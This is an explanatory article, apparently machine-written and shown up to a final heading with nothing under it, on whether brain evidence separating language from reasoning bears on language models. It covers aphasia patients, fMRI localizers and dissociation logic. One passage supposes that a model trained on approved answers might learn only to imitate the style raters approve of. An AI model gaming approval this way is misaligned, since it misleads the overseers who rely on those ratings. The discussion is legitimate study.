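# What the separation of language and thought in the brain implies about reasoning and values in language models

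## What do language, thought and values mean here, and how are they told apart?

In the adult human brain, the areas that process language are largely distinct from the areas used to solve hard problems or work out what others believe. The evidence comes from brain scans of healthy people and from patients with aphasia, the loss of the ability to produce or understand language after brain damage. People commonly cite this evidence in arguments about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these systems write fluently and people disagree about what else they can infer from that fluency.

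One of the patients, G.S., is a 50-year-old man with large lesions in his left frontal and temporal lobes. He scored at or near chance on tests of grammar and had great trouble working out who splashed whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) gave him pairs of number lists, such as 5 7 followed by 7 5 7, and asked him to find the rule that turned the first list into the second. He found 39 of 40 rules and drew diagrams of some of them, including "reverse the numbers".

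A stranger might write a letter recommending an investment, in faultless prose, and add that he has checked the figures twice and wants only what is best for the reader. The reader can't tell from the grammar whether he checked anything or who stands to profit. An honest adviser, a swindler or a language model could have written the same letter, word for word.

Readers rarely pause over such letters because they are used to treating sentences as evidence of a mind. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that people who hear a sentence normally assume a rational, thinking agent produced it, and with human speakers they are usually right. Alan Turing relied on the same link in his 1950 test of machine intelligence, which uses conversation to probe what a machine knows and how it reasons. But people also make the assumption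 too easily, as when they credited Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, with intelligence and intentions. A language model plainly has skill with language, but whether it reasons and whether it has goals are separate questions that need their own evidence, and they are hard to discuss without clear definitions.

### Language, thought, goals and values

Language is a system of conventional symbols that maps forms to meanings. The forms are words, parts of words and the patterns that combine them. Speech, writing and signing are ways of transmitting these forms. Anyone can hear, repeat and spell the made-up word "blork" without attaching a meaning to it, because perception and articulation don't require a link from form to meaning. A person can also lose speech but keep language. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape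 of the human brain*, recall the neurologist Paul Broca's patient who could utter only the syllable "tan" but had no other linguistic deficit.

Thought here means knowledge of the world and reasoning over that knowledge, including drawing inferences and making predictions, as defined in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024). The definition doesn't mention words, so whether people think in words has to be settled by experiment. Many people have an inner voice that seems to narrate their thoughts, but that experience alone doesn't show whether they reason with the voice or it only accompanies their reasoning.

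A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour keeps bringing about even when circumstances and wording change. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal in this minimal sense, because it returns the room to 20 degrees after a cold night or an open window. Values are stable priorities among outcomes that guide choices. The thermostat has no values because it has only one goal. It also lacks agency, which is the capacity to choose actions for their expected effect on a goal. A chess player who gives up a queen to win three moves later has that capacity. These definitions do not require consciousness or feeling.

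Statements about values are language, and they may not match the speaker's actual values. If a factory manager says that safety comes first but postpones every inspection that would slow production, those choices show that the manager ranks output above safety. Choices are most informative when two outcomes conflict, because a manager who never has to choose between safety and output can praise both without giving up either.

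Defining goals by outcomes can lead an observer to miss a goal that someone lacks the skill to achieve. A weak chess player who badly wants to win will still lose most games. Almost everything a person or a machine does depends on both skill and goals, but an observer can partly separate the two by making the task easier, for instance by leaving the weak player an obvious winning move and seeing whether the player takes it.

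### Two kinds of linguistic competence

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of language skill. Formal linguistic competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. Functional linguistic competence is using language to understand and act in the world, and it draws on reasoning, knowledge and social understanding.

Their sentence "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" illustrates formal competence. The verb has to agree with "keys", although six words separate them, and not with "cabinet", which is right beside it. A speaker can get this right without knowing anything about keys or kitchens. Another of their examples, "You're 15, you can't go to a bar", requires both kinds of competence. Its grammar is easy, but a speaker who means it has to know that bars have a minimum age, compare that age with the listener's, and expect the listener to fill in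 the step that the sentence leaves out.

The distinction applies to abilities more than to sentences. Someone who uses the sentence about the keys to help a friend find them has to know where the keys are, and that knowledge is not grammatical. Formal competence includes grammar, but also knowing what words mean and how their meanings combine in a phrase. General knowledge, such as the fact that pumpkins are typically orange, counts as functional because a person can show it by sorting pictures, without using words. Functional competence therefore consists of several different abilities, and a speaker or a machine may have some and lack others.

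### What a dissociation can show

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is lost or inactive while another is intact. When a patient fails one task and passes another, the two tasks may depend on different parts of the mind, or they may depend on the same part and one may demand more of it. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, takes from the psychologist Tim Shallice the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so a damaged reading system can fail on them and still process common ones. It would be odd to conclude from this case that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

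A double dissociation adds a second patient with the reverse pattern. The standard example comes from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient H.M. could still repeat a string of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, K.F., could recall only the first of two digits after a severe head injury, but his long-term learning was normal. Psychologists in the 1960s had assumed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, which implied that K.F.'s long-term learning should have been impaired too.

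The second patient strengthens the evidence because the two patients together rule out the possibility that both tasks depend on a single resource, provided that having more of it never makes performance worse. Suppose there were such a resource, and damage left patient A with an amount *a* of it and patient B with an amount *b*. If A does better than B on the first task, then *a* > *b*. If B does better than A on the second task, then *b* > *a*. These cannot both be true. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, use the same reasoning for studies of visual awareness, where two measures cannot both rise and fall with one underlying source if they move in opposite directions.

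Shallice worked out that a double dissociation requires comparing the patients with each other on each task. Suppose patient A, with mild damage, scores 95 per cent on the first task and 70 on the second, while patient B, with severe damage, scores 5 and 20. Each patient does better on a different task, but this isn't a double dissociation because B is worse than A at both. Damage to a single resource can explain all four scores if performance on the first task holds up well under mild damage and then collapses as the damage gets worse.

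Even a true crossover does not prove that two tasks depend on separate parts. Davies describes a system with two components in which both tasks use both components, but each task relies more heavily on a different one. Partial damage to one component or the other would then produce the crossover, although neither task has machinery of its own. Shallice gives a simpler counterexample. One person may have a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of vision and see well at 9 degrees, while another has the reverse, and nobody would say that the two positions belong to different mental faculties. Davies concludes that inferring separate parts from a double dissociation is an inference to the best explanation, as in the rest of empirical science. Such evidence can favour one theory over another without settling the question.

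The explanation from difficulty is already hard to defend for a patient like G.S. It would require that finding the rule behind a set of number lists takes less of some shared resource than understanding "The diver splashed the dolphin", which healthy adults do without effort. This is still possible, since grammar might be unusually vulnerable to brain damage. But that defence is much harder to make when other people have impaired reasoning and largely intact language, and Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson cite evidence of both kinds of case.

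Many people with aphasia also do poorly on reasoning tests, but this doesn't show that language and reasoning share machinery. The language areas lie close to areas with other functions, and a stroke can damage both. We would therefore expect joint impairment even if language and reasoning only used neighbouring areas. Intact reasoning in someone who has lost nearly all language is difficult to reconcile with shared machinery, so a few such patients can outweigh a large group with mixed losses. Kean and colleagues add that the aphasia has to be profound, because a mildly affected patient might be reasoning with whatever language remains.

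Such a patient shows that a task can be done without language. But healthy people may use a different method, so researchers also have to observe their brain activity while they do the task.

### Finding the language network in each brain

Functional MRI measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity in each of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. A researcher could scan people while they read and again while they reason, and check whether the same voxels respond. But language areas differ in size and position from person to person, so the same point on a standard brain map may belong to the language network in one person and to a neighbouring network in another. A study that averages many brains can therefore report an overlap between networks that no individual brain contains.

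A localizer gets round this by comparing two matched conditions to find the areas that respond to one ability in each person separately. In the usual language localizer, people read sentences such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake" and strings of pronounceable non-words such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". Both involve seeing and recognising letters, but only the sentences have the words and structure of a real language. Subtracting the response to the non-words from the response to the sentences therefore leaves mainly the activity that goes with language. Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, pooled such scans from 806 people. Most read the items one word at a time, at 450 milliseconds per word, in two runs of about six minutes each.

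The next step is to choose voxels. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* took broad zones where language areas usually lie and selected the 10 per cent of voxels in each zone that responded most strongly to sentences compared with non-words. This made it possible to measure how those voxels responded during a different task. Careful studies select the voxels with one part of the data and measure their response to language with another, because a chance fluctuation that helped a voxel get selected would otherwise inflate its measured response.

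This procedure finds the language network, a set of connected areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond when a person understands or produces language in any modality. The result does not depend on the particular stimuli. Comparing brain responses to ordinary speech and to the same speech played backwards finds the same network, and so does a statistical analysis of which areas' activity fluctuates together while a person rests.

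Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but an active area may not be necessary for it. Studies of people with brain damage can test whether it is. For example, the language network responds to some degree when healthy adults judge the meaning of pictures, yet Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev report that patients with severe aphasia do such a task without impairment. The case for separating language from thought is strongest where both methods agree.

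Two other networks matter for the comparison. The multiple demand network, in frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain, responds to many kinds of effortful problem solving. Kean and colleagues located it by asking people to keep track of either eight squares in a grid or only four. The theory of mind network responds when people work out what another person believes, wants or intends. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* describes a localizer for this network that compares short stories about false beliefs with stories about false physical states. A false-belief story might describe a woman who looks for her keys where she left them, unaware that her son has moved them. A false physical state might be an old photograph showing a tree that has since fallen. Both kinds of story require reading and understanding outdated information,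 but only the false-belief stories require thinking about someone's mind.

### How a language model is built and trained

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the lists using information from across the text so far. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. The last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

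Training begins with next-token prediction on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that followed, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm traces the error back through the layers and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. The penalty does not distinguish formal from functional competence. It falls when the model gets the verb right in the sentence about the keys, and also when the model captures facts about the world or the likely intentions of a character in a story, where these help to narrow down the next word.

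Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also reward correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. This training makes the outputs that led to correct answers more likely. On such problems the model usually writes a chain of thought, which is text in which it works through the problem before answering. Because each new token depends on the text so far, the model can use intermediate results it has written down.

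Training rewards a language model for producing likely text, answers that people prefer and solutions that pass a check. The model's goal may differ from the developer's training objective, because a goal is identified by the outcomes that the model's behaviour keeps producing after circumstances change. For example, a model trained on approved answers might have learned to pursue what its raters cared about, or only to imitate the style of answer they approve of.

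Researchers can also intervene inside a model, which they can rarely do with a person. In an ablation, they remove or silence part of the network, for example by setting chosen activations to zero, and test which abilities suffer. This resembles a brain lesion, but the experimenter can choose exactly what to damage, undo the damage afterwards, and silence an equal number of randomly chosen units as a control. Researchers can demonstrate both halves of a double dissociation in a single model. They can also use localizers, comparing responses to sentences and non-words to identify units in the network instead of voxels. Davies's caution still applies, because two tasks may use all the same units and still depend on some of them to different degrees.

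## What can people still do after losing language?

G.S., who found the rules behind the number lists, was one of two patients Kean and colleagues tested. They also scanned 29 healthy adults. They studied logic because the case for thinking in language looks strongest there. Sentences and logical arguments are both complicated structures made of small parts, and many philosophers and linguists have taken this similarity as a sign that people reason in sentences. The similarity alone is weak evidence, because computer programs and melodies have the same kind of structure. If people reason in sentences, the language network should respond more when a task requires more logic, and people with profound aphasia should do badly at logic.

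### Logic in the scanner

The first task was rule induction, which means working out a general rule from examples. Suppose 5 7 becomes 7 5 7 and 6 8 becomes 8 6 8, and the participant has to work out what 8 6 3 becomes. At least three rules fit both examples: copying the last number to the front, which gives 3 8 6 3; copying the second number to the front, which gives 6 8 6 3; and copying the largest number to the front, which gives 8 8 6 3. If the participant answers 3 8 6 3 and learns that this is right, the other two rules are eliminated.

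Other rules included adding 2 to every number, deleting repeats, and rotating a list by three places, so that 4 1 9 2 6 becomes 2 6 4 1 9. After eight lists, the researchers revealed the rule with a diagram, and the participant applied it to two more. Because both phases involve reading digits and typing answers, subtracting the brain's response in the second phase from its response in the first leaves mainly the activity involved in searching for the rule.

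The second task tested deduction with syllogisms. The easy problems used modus ponens: if a block is large, it isn't yellow; the block is large; therefore, it isn't yellow. The hard problems used modus tollens. The rule was the same, but the block was yellow, and the participant had to work backwards to see that it couldn't be large. Half the problems used made-up words such as "tep" and "ag". The easy and hard problems contained much the same sentences, so they differed mostly in logic.

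In the third task, matrix reasoning, participants saw four geometric patterns and picked the one that didn't belong. The easy version had three copies of a simple shape and one different shape, which people can spot at a glance. In the hard version, participants had to guess what the patterns had in common (induction) and eliminate options that broke the rule (deduction).

Kean and colleagues located each person's language network using the usual sentences and non-words, then measured how strongly it responded to the extra logic in each task. The responses below are percentage changes in the MRI signal.

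| Comparison | People | Extra response in the language network | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences, minus reading non-words | 29 | 1.55 | < 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule, minus applying it | 17 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard syllogisms, minus easy ones | 23 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard patterns, minus easy ones | 17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Induction has a statistically reliable effect on the language network, but it is only about a sixth as large as the effect of sentences. Even while people were searching for a rule, the network responded no more than when they read non-words.

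The result for deduction is more striking. Participants were slower and less accurate on the hard syllogisms, but the response in their language network barely changed. The network responded strongly to all the syllogisms, about as much as to ordinary sentences of similar length, since people had to read them to solve them. It also responded as much to problems about a "tep", a made-up word, as to problems about a block, even though nonsense sentences normally produce a weaker response than real ones. Kean and colleagues suspect that participants treated every word as a variable, so the language network only worked out how the parts of each sentence were related, and other areas drew the inference.

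A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the effect is zero, and the estimate for matrices isn't far below the one for induction. Easy syllogisms also require an inference, and the subtraction removes the activity it produces. The scans are therefore good evidence that the language network doesn't do the extra work when logic gets harder, but weaker evidence that it contributes nothing. The patients provide a more direct test, because most of their language network is damaged.

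### Two patients and forty controls

S.A. was 78 when Kean and colleagues tested him. He had lived with aphasia since he was 45, when an infection between the brain and its outer covering damaged the left side of his brain. G.S. had his stroke at 48, only two years before he was tested. Both men scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar.

They did the number-list task on paper, with up to 14 lists for each rule, and moved on to the next rule after four correct answers in a row. Since they wrote out each answer in full, four lucky guesses in a row would be very unlikely. S.A. solved 19 of the 25 rules he attempted, and G.S. solved 39 of 40. On a standard matrix test, in which the person chooses the missing pattern from five options, S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26. These scores are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. If scores follow a bell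 curve, both men did better than about 96 per cent of people their age.

The number-list task has no published norms, so the researchers gave it to 40 healthy people of similar age, ten rules each. They compared each patient with this group using a test by John Crawford and David Howell. The obvious method would be to count how many standard deviations the patient is from the group's average, but that treats the average and the standard deviation as exact when they are estimates from a small sample. Crawford and Howell's formula allows for this:

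*t* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s* × √((*n* + 1) / *n*))

Here *x* is the patient's score, *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' scores, and *n* is the number of controls. The square root comes from adding the spread of individual scores, *s*², to the uncertainty in the controls' mean, *s*²/*n*. The researcher then looks up *t* in a *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the bell curve when *n* is small.

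In an invented example, 40 controls solve 85 per cent of the rules on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and a patient solves 76 per cent. Then *t* is −9 divided by 12.15, or about −0.74, and *p* is about 0.46, so a healthy person could easily be that far from the average. But the test can miss a moderate impairment, because the patient would have to score below about 60 per cent to differ significantly from the controls at the usual 5 per cent level. In the actual comparison, neither S.A. nor G.S. differed significantly from the controls, with both *p* values above 0.499. G.S. solved 39 of 40 rules, which is more persuasive than the test result because it leaves little room for a hidden deficit. S.A. solved about three quarters, so a mild loss is harder to exclude, although his matrix score makes a general loss of reasoning implausible.

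Only two patients took part because aphasia this severe is rare. Neither did the syllogisms, which a person has to read. The claim that pure deduction doesn't depend on language therefore rests on the scans, and Kean and colleagues say researchers still need to test deduction non-verbally.

### Which areas respond to logic instead

The multiple demand network was the obvious candidate. It responded strongly to rule induction and to the hard matrices. *Deduction and Induction Dissociate in the Human Brain* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2024) had also reported that induction produces its own fine-grained pattern of activity within that network.

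However, the multiple demand network responded no more strongly to the hard syllogisms than to the easy ones (*p* > 0.48). This is surprising because the network responds to many kinds of difficult task, and people did find the hard syllogisms more difficult. When Kean and colleagues searched the whole brain, they found other frontal and parietal areas that responded more to the hard syllogisms. Induction and deduction thus seem to use partly different brain areas, and damage could in principle impair one and spare the other. Good performance on one reasoning task is therefore only limited evidence about the rest, so the other abilities need their own tests.

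### Arithmetic

Arithmetic has often seemed to depend on language. Children learn the times tables as strings of words, and an expression with brackets has parts nested inside other parts, as a sentence does. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia on arithmetic problems whose structure matched the grammar they had lost. One of them, S.A., was then 57. He is almost certainly the S.A. of the later study, since his age and illness match and Rosemary Varley worked on both. S.A. and P.R. each had about ten years of schooling or a little more, while S.O. had been a university professor with advanced training in mathematics.

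A listener needs word order to tell who killed whom in "The man killed the lion", because "The lion killed the man" has the same words. Order matters in subtraction too, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers. The men heard or read such sentences and chose between two pictures, and they solved the matching arithmetic problems on paper.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences, of 100 (chance is 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
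| Written reversible sentences, of 100 (chance is 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Reversible subtractions, of 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Reversible divisions, of 40 | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Expressions with brackets, of 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |
| Multiplying by 13, 15 or 18, of 36 | 36 | 32 | 33 |

The three men's bracket scores were weaker than their other scores, but they mostly followed the brackets and made other kinds of mistakes. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right will get 24 instead of 6. Only seven of the men's 52 wrong answers were of this kind.

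In another test, S.A., S.O. and P.R. had to give a number bigger than 1 but smaller than 2, then a bigger one that was still below 2, and so on. A person can continue indefinitely by applying the same step to each result, much as a speaker can keep adding clauses to a sentence. In a version of this test, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, then began raising the last digit, and later went back to adding decimal places. S.A. gave 30 acceptable numbers out of 30, S.O. 29 and P.R. 19. None of the three could build a new clause in speech or writing.

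S.A.'s results suggest that he didn't calculate by silently saying number words. He matched spoken words for numbers from 20 to 100 to the right digits only 46 per cent of the time, yet he got 19 of 20 additions right, in a set that included sums such as 362 + 759. If he had been adding in spoken words, his trouble with them should have led to many wrong answers. The evidence against his using written number words is weaker, because he was much better at matching those. All three men handled digits without error, and Varley and colleagues conclude that digits and the ideas behind them are enough for calculation.

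S.A. and P.R. multiplied well despite extensive damage to the left angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain. S.O., whose angular gyrus was intact, had the most trouble, with 13 of 20 ordinary multiplications right. Scans show that multiplication activates this region, and some researchers had concluded that people retrieve the times tables there in verbal form. The three men's results contradict that conclusion.

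Varley and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the men's grammar and their arithmetic. Language and mathematics may each have their own machinery for nested structure, or both may use one general mechanism that the men's brain damage has cut off from language but not from numbers. On either explanation, the men calculated without translating the problem into sentences. However, Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) found that across larger groups of people with brain damage, problems with exact numbers tend to accompany problems with language (*Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*).

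### Beliefs, causes and plans

A person who understands almost no language can't follow a story about someone's beliefs, or even the instructions for a test. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the logic study, told Scientific American that researchers have to give such patients all their instructions without words. Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a man with agrammatic aphasia could still reason about causes and about other people's beliefs. A report of a second patient with intact theory of mind followed a year later.

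A third patient, P.H., whose case Kean and colleagues also cite, could no longer reliably process sentences like "Anna thinks that the keys are in the drawer." Such a sentence can be true even when the keys are somewhere else, because the false part sits inside a larger sentence about Anna. Some psychologists think that children come to understand false beliefs by mastering this construction. P.H. still got almost everything right on tests of false belief, and also on a wordless test of second-order belief, which means what one person believes about another person's belief. An adult evidently doesn't need the construction to keep reasoning about beliefs, though children may still need it to learn about them.

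Discover's *Rethinking The Brain's Mind Modules?* describes a man whose dementia had severely shrunk his left temporal lobe and taken away his use of language. He still performed quite normally on theory of mind tests that researchers had adapted to avoid words. Other patients do less well. In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, 14 people with a progressive loss of grammar made more errors than healthy people on a test that used wordless videos about false beliefs.

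The evidence on causal reasoning and planning is less detailed. Varley (2009), in *Science without grammar*, examined whether people with severe agrammatic aphasia understand causes and can form, test and revise hypotheses, as scientists do. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson list causal and scientific reasoning, navigation and planning among the abilities that some people with severe aphasia keep. They cite only one study on planning, so the patient evidence for it is thinner than for arithmetic or theory of mind.

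Brain scans add some support for the idea that planning can survive the loss of language, because the language network responds little when healthy people hold information in mind or override a habit. Planning uses both skills, and so does rule induction, since a person has to remember a guess, check it against the next list and drop it if it fails. Still, finding a rule on a sheet of paper is much easier than organising a week or a journey, so researchers can't infer from success at the paper task that someone can plan.

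### Scans of social reasoning

Earlier scanning studies reported that language areas respond when people think about minds. Many used the theory of mind localizer, which compares stories about false beliefs with matched stories about outdated photographs. The two sets of stories differ in wording as well as subject matter, and the language network might respond to the wording alone.

Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network*, separated theory of mind from language by adding a test without language, in which people watched a short animated Pixar film. The theory of mind network responded more to stories about beliefs than to stories about photographs, and more to moments in the film about characters' mental states than to other moments. The language network also responded more to the belief stories, but not to the mental-state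 moments in the film. In a poster on the same work, Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2023) report that linguistic features of the stories account for 84 per cent of the language network's apparent response to beliefs. They also found responses to social content at the edges of the network, in its right-hemisphere counterparts and in the angular gyri. Those areas did not respond specifically to mental states, and may just process the meaning of what people see.

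Short, matched stories don't closely resemble social life, so *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* used longer, more natural material. Forty-three people listened to stories and dialogues, watched silent animations and live-action films, or heard an explanatory text that didn't describe any characters' thoughts. The researchers measured how synchronized each network's activity was across people, assuming that brains processing the same content would show similar rises and falls in activity. Activity in the theory of mind network was synchronized when the material was rich in mental states, with or without words, but only weakly synchronized for the explanatory text. Activity in the language network was more synchronized for material with words than for material without them. Because such different methods gave consistent results, the earlier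 overlap was probably due to wording.

### Reading computer code

Computer code resembles language more than sums or silent films do. It has a vocabulary, a grammar and nested statements, and people write it partly for other people to read. People also began programming too recently for the brain to have evolved a special area for it. If any kind of reasoning uses the language network, reasoning about code is a good candidate.

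For *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 people who knew the programming language Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, in which children arrange pictures to animate a cartoon character. On some trials participants read a short program, and on others they read an English description of the same steps. Each time, they predicted the result. Both versions require the same operations, such as adding numbers or following the character's movements, so comparing brain activity between them separates the effect of reading code from that of solving the problem it describes.

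The multiple demand network responded more strongly to code than to the English version, in both hemispheres and for both programming languages. The language network responded more strongly to the English version. Its response to ScratchJr was no greater than its response to non-words, but it responded somewhat to Python. English words in the programs seemed a likely cause, so Ivanova and colleagues had replaced the meaningful names in half of the Python programs with Japanese ones. This made no difference, even for people who knew no Japanese. The researchers think the response came mostly from the problems the code described, but they cannot fully explain it.

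The other study, *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference in the fronto-parietal network* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020), scanned 15 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. It compared their brain activity for real Python functions with their activity for scrambled ones, which they only had to remember. Real code produced more activity in frontal and parietal areas. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because the programmers took longer to respond to the scrambled code. They also did logic problems, mathematics, a language task and a simple test of attention. The pattern of activity for code overlapped most with the one for logic. Its overlap with language was low on average, and only half the programmers showed more overlap than would occur by chance.

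The overlap with logic and the finding that hard syllogisms don't engage the multiple demand network can both hold, because the studies made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared logic problems with language problems, and the logic problems took longer and produced more errors. Their map of logic can therefore include areas that respond to effort in general. Kean and colleagues largely removed such areas from their results by comparing one syllogism with another.

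Liu and colleagues did find some link between code and language. People whose language activity was more concentrated in the left hemisphere also had more left-sided activity for code, and differences in one accounted for about two thirds of the differences in the other. Language may therefore influence which side of the brain people use for code as they learn it, even if skilled programmers then read code mostly with areas outside the language areas.

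### Is language necessary for thought?

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson use results like these to argue that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any form of thought that researchers have tested so far. They argue that it isn't sufficient because some people speak well but reason badly. They argue that it isn't necessary because brain scans suggest that healthy people can think in these ways without using their language network, and studies of patients suggest that people can still do so after losing language.

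A single patient can refute the claim that everyone needs language for a task, but only if that patient has lost the language the task supposedly requires. The three men in the arithmetic study could still match most single words to pictures, so their results are better evidence about grammar than about vocabulary. A few surviving words could have been enough for them to think in language. That explanation is less convincing for S.A.'s sums, which he did accurately despite trouble with spoken number words, and for number-list rules that depend on the order of the digits and not on the meaning of any word.

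The patients could still use symbols. S.A. wrote digits, and G.S. drew diagrams of the rules he had found. People can reduce a picture of nine objects to the word "nine" or the digit 9, and Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson point out that doing mathematics with digits doesn't engage the language network. Some arguments that complex thought needs language may show only that it needs some kind of symbol, or somewhere to write down intermediate steps.

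All these patients learned to talk long before they lost language, and language may have helped them acquire the abilities they kept. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign offer a partial check on this, because some of them grow up with little or no language, sometimes for years. This harms them in many ways, and some kinds of reasoning develop late. But they can still learn mathematics, reason about chains of causes and build detailed knowledge of the world. Apes, crows, octopuses and infants who can't yet speak also solve problems that require inference.

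The argument is strongest against the view that adults think in words and grammar and could not think without them. It leaves open whether language makes some thinking faster or more accurate, which Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson describe as a complex and controversial question. They also accept that someone may yet find a kind of thinking that engages the language network and that people with severe aphasia cannot do, but they know of none.

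## How far does the evidence from brains reach?

People often use the evidence from patients and scans to support three different claims. The first, which the experiments test, is that adults can reason without their language network. The second is that people could learn to reason without ever having a language. The third and strongest is that language adds nothing to thought. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, because people might need language to learn to reason even if they no longer need it to reason as adults. Some researchers dispute even the first claim.

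### Reasoning in larger groups of patients

S.A. and G.S. reason well, but in larger groups, patients with worse language tend to reason worse. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, analysed the scores of 81 people who had had a stroke in the left hemisphere, 46 of whom had aphasia. All had taken the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number when told only whether each choice is right. The rule changes from time to time without warning. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six stages, compared with 4.4 for patients without it. Patients who understood speech better tended to score higher, but scores had no reliable link to how fluently patients spoke or how well they named objects. None of the seven patients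 with the types of aphasia that harm comprehension most got past the first stage.

Kean and colleagues give the familiar reply that one stroke can damage neighbouring language and reasoning areas together. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the injuries, which were on average more than three times larger in the patients with aphasia. But injuries of the same size can be in different places, and adjusting for size doesn't account for that. Baldo and colleagues also accept that separate, overlapping networks could explain their results.

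They also tried to show that the loss was specific to reasoning. In a group of 60 patients, those with aphasia did significantly worse than those without at putting pictures in order to tell a story (35 per cent against 61). The patients with aphasia also scored lower at spotting what was missing from a drawing, which takes less reasoning (49 per cent against 68), but this difference was not significant after adjustment for age, schooling, time since the stroke and size of injury. By the tests' published norms, however, five of the 37 patients with aphasia scored in the impaired range on the story task and seven on the missing-detail task, which is hard to reconcile with a loss confined to reasoning.

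Baldo and colleagues have a better argument about who took part in the case studies. Most of the patients known for intact reasoning had lost grammar but could still match single words to pictures. Baldo and colleagues agree that such people can reason well, and found the same in their own data. They think the real test is someone who can't produce meaningful language even silently, and they found nobody like that who did well at card sorting. P.H., who passed the tests of false belief, did very badly at card sorting. One patient with very poor comprehension may be an exception, having scored 70 per cent on the picture stories. That is above the average for patients without aphasia, though Baldo and colleagues describe it as moderately impaired.

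The matrix reasoning scores of S.A. and G.S. are evidence against the view that reasoning generally requires language, since an earlier study by Baldo's group had linked aphasia to poor performance on a similar test. But the best-documented loss in both men is of grammar. A patient who could still reason after losing words as completely as these men lost grammar would be stronger evidence, but would also be very hard to test.

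### Occupying people with words

Researchers can also interfere with language in healthy people, for example by asking them to repeat syllables or echo a recorded voice while solving a problem. If people reason in words, this should hurt their reasoning. Baldo and colleagues cite several experiments in which it did, whereas tapping a rhythm did much less harm.

Any second task takes attention away from the first, and tapping may be easier than talking. Kean and colleagues therefore say that such an experiment needs a non-verbal distraction that is as hard as the verbal one when people do each alone. The verbal distraction must also disrupt performance reliably more, which means testing the difference between the two effects. Suppose accuracy falls from 90 to 75 per cent with talking and to 80 per cent with tapping. The 15-point drop may be statistically significant when the 10-point drop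 isn't, but the argument depends on whether the five-point difference between them is significant. The researchers should also show that the non-verbal distraction disrupts some other task, because otherwise it may be too weak to disrupt anything.

Controlling for the difficulty of a distraction can change an experiment's result. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* describes an experiment in which a verbal distraction impaired reasoning about false beliefs and a non-verbal one did not. When other researchers matched the difficulty of the two distractions more closely, both impaired this reasoning to a similar degree.

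Even a well-controlled experiment may interfere with the wrong brain areas. Repeating a syllable mainly occupies the areas that control and perceive speech, whereas theories of thinking in language are usually about words and grammar, which the language network handles. Kean and colleagues say that many experiments fall short of these standards, and they know of none that gives unambiguous evidence that people rely on words or grammar to think. They leave open the possibility that people use language briefly while reasoning, which functional MRI could easily miss but electrodes inside the skull might detect.

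Inner speech may be a habit that helps some people with some problems. Fedorenko argues in Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026) that complex thought can't depend on it, because a fair number of people report having none. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which inner speech helped European Americans with nonverbal reasoning but could hinder East Asian Americans on some tasks. They conclude that people learn to use it and that its value varies. This fits their more modest claim that language supports reasoning, and makes it unlikely that everyone reasons in inner speech.

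### Is there a bounded language network?

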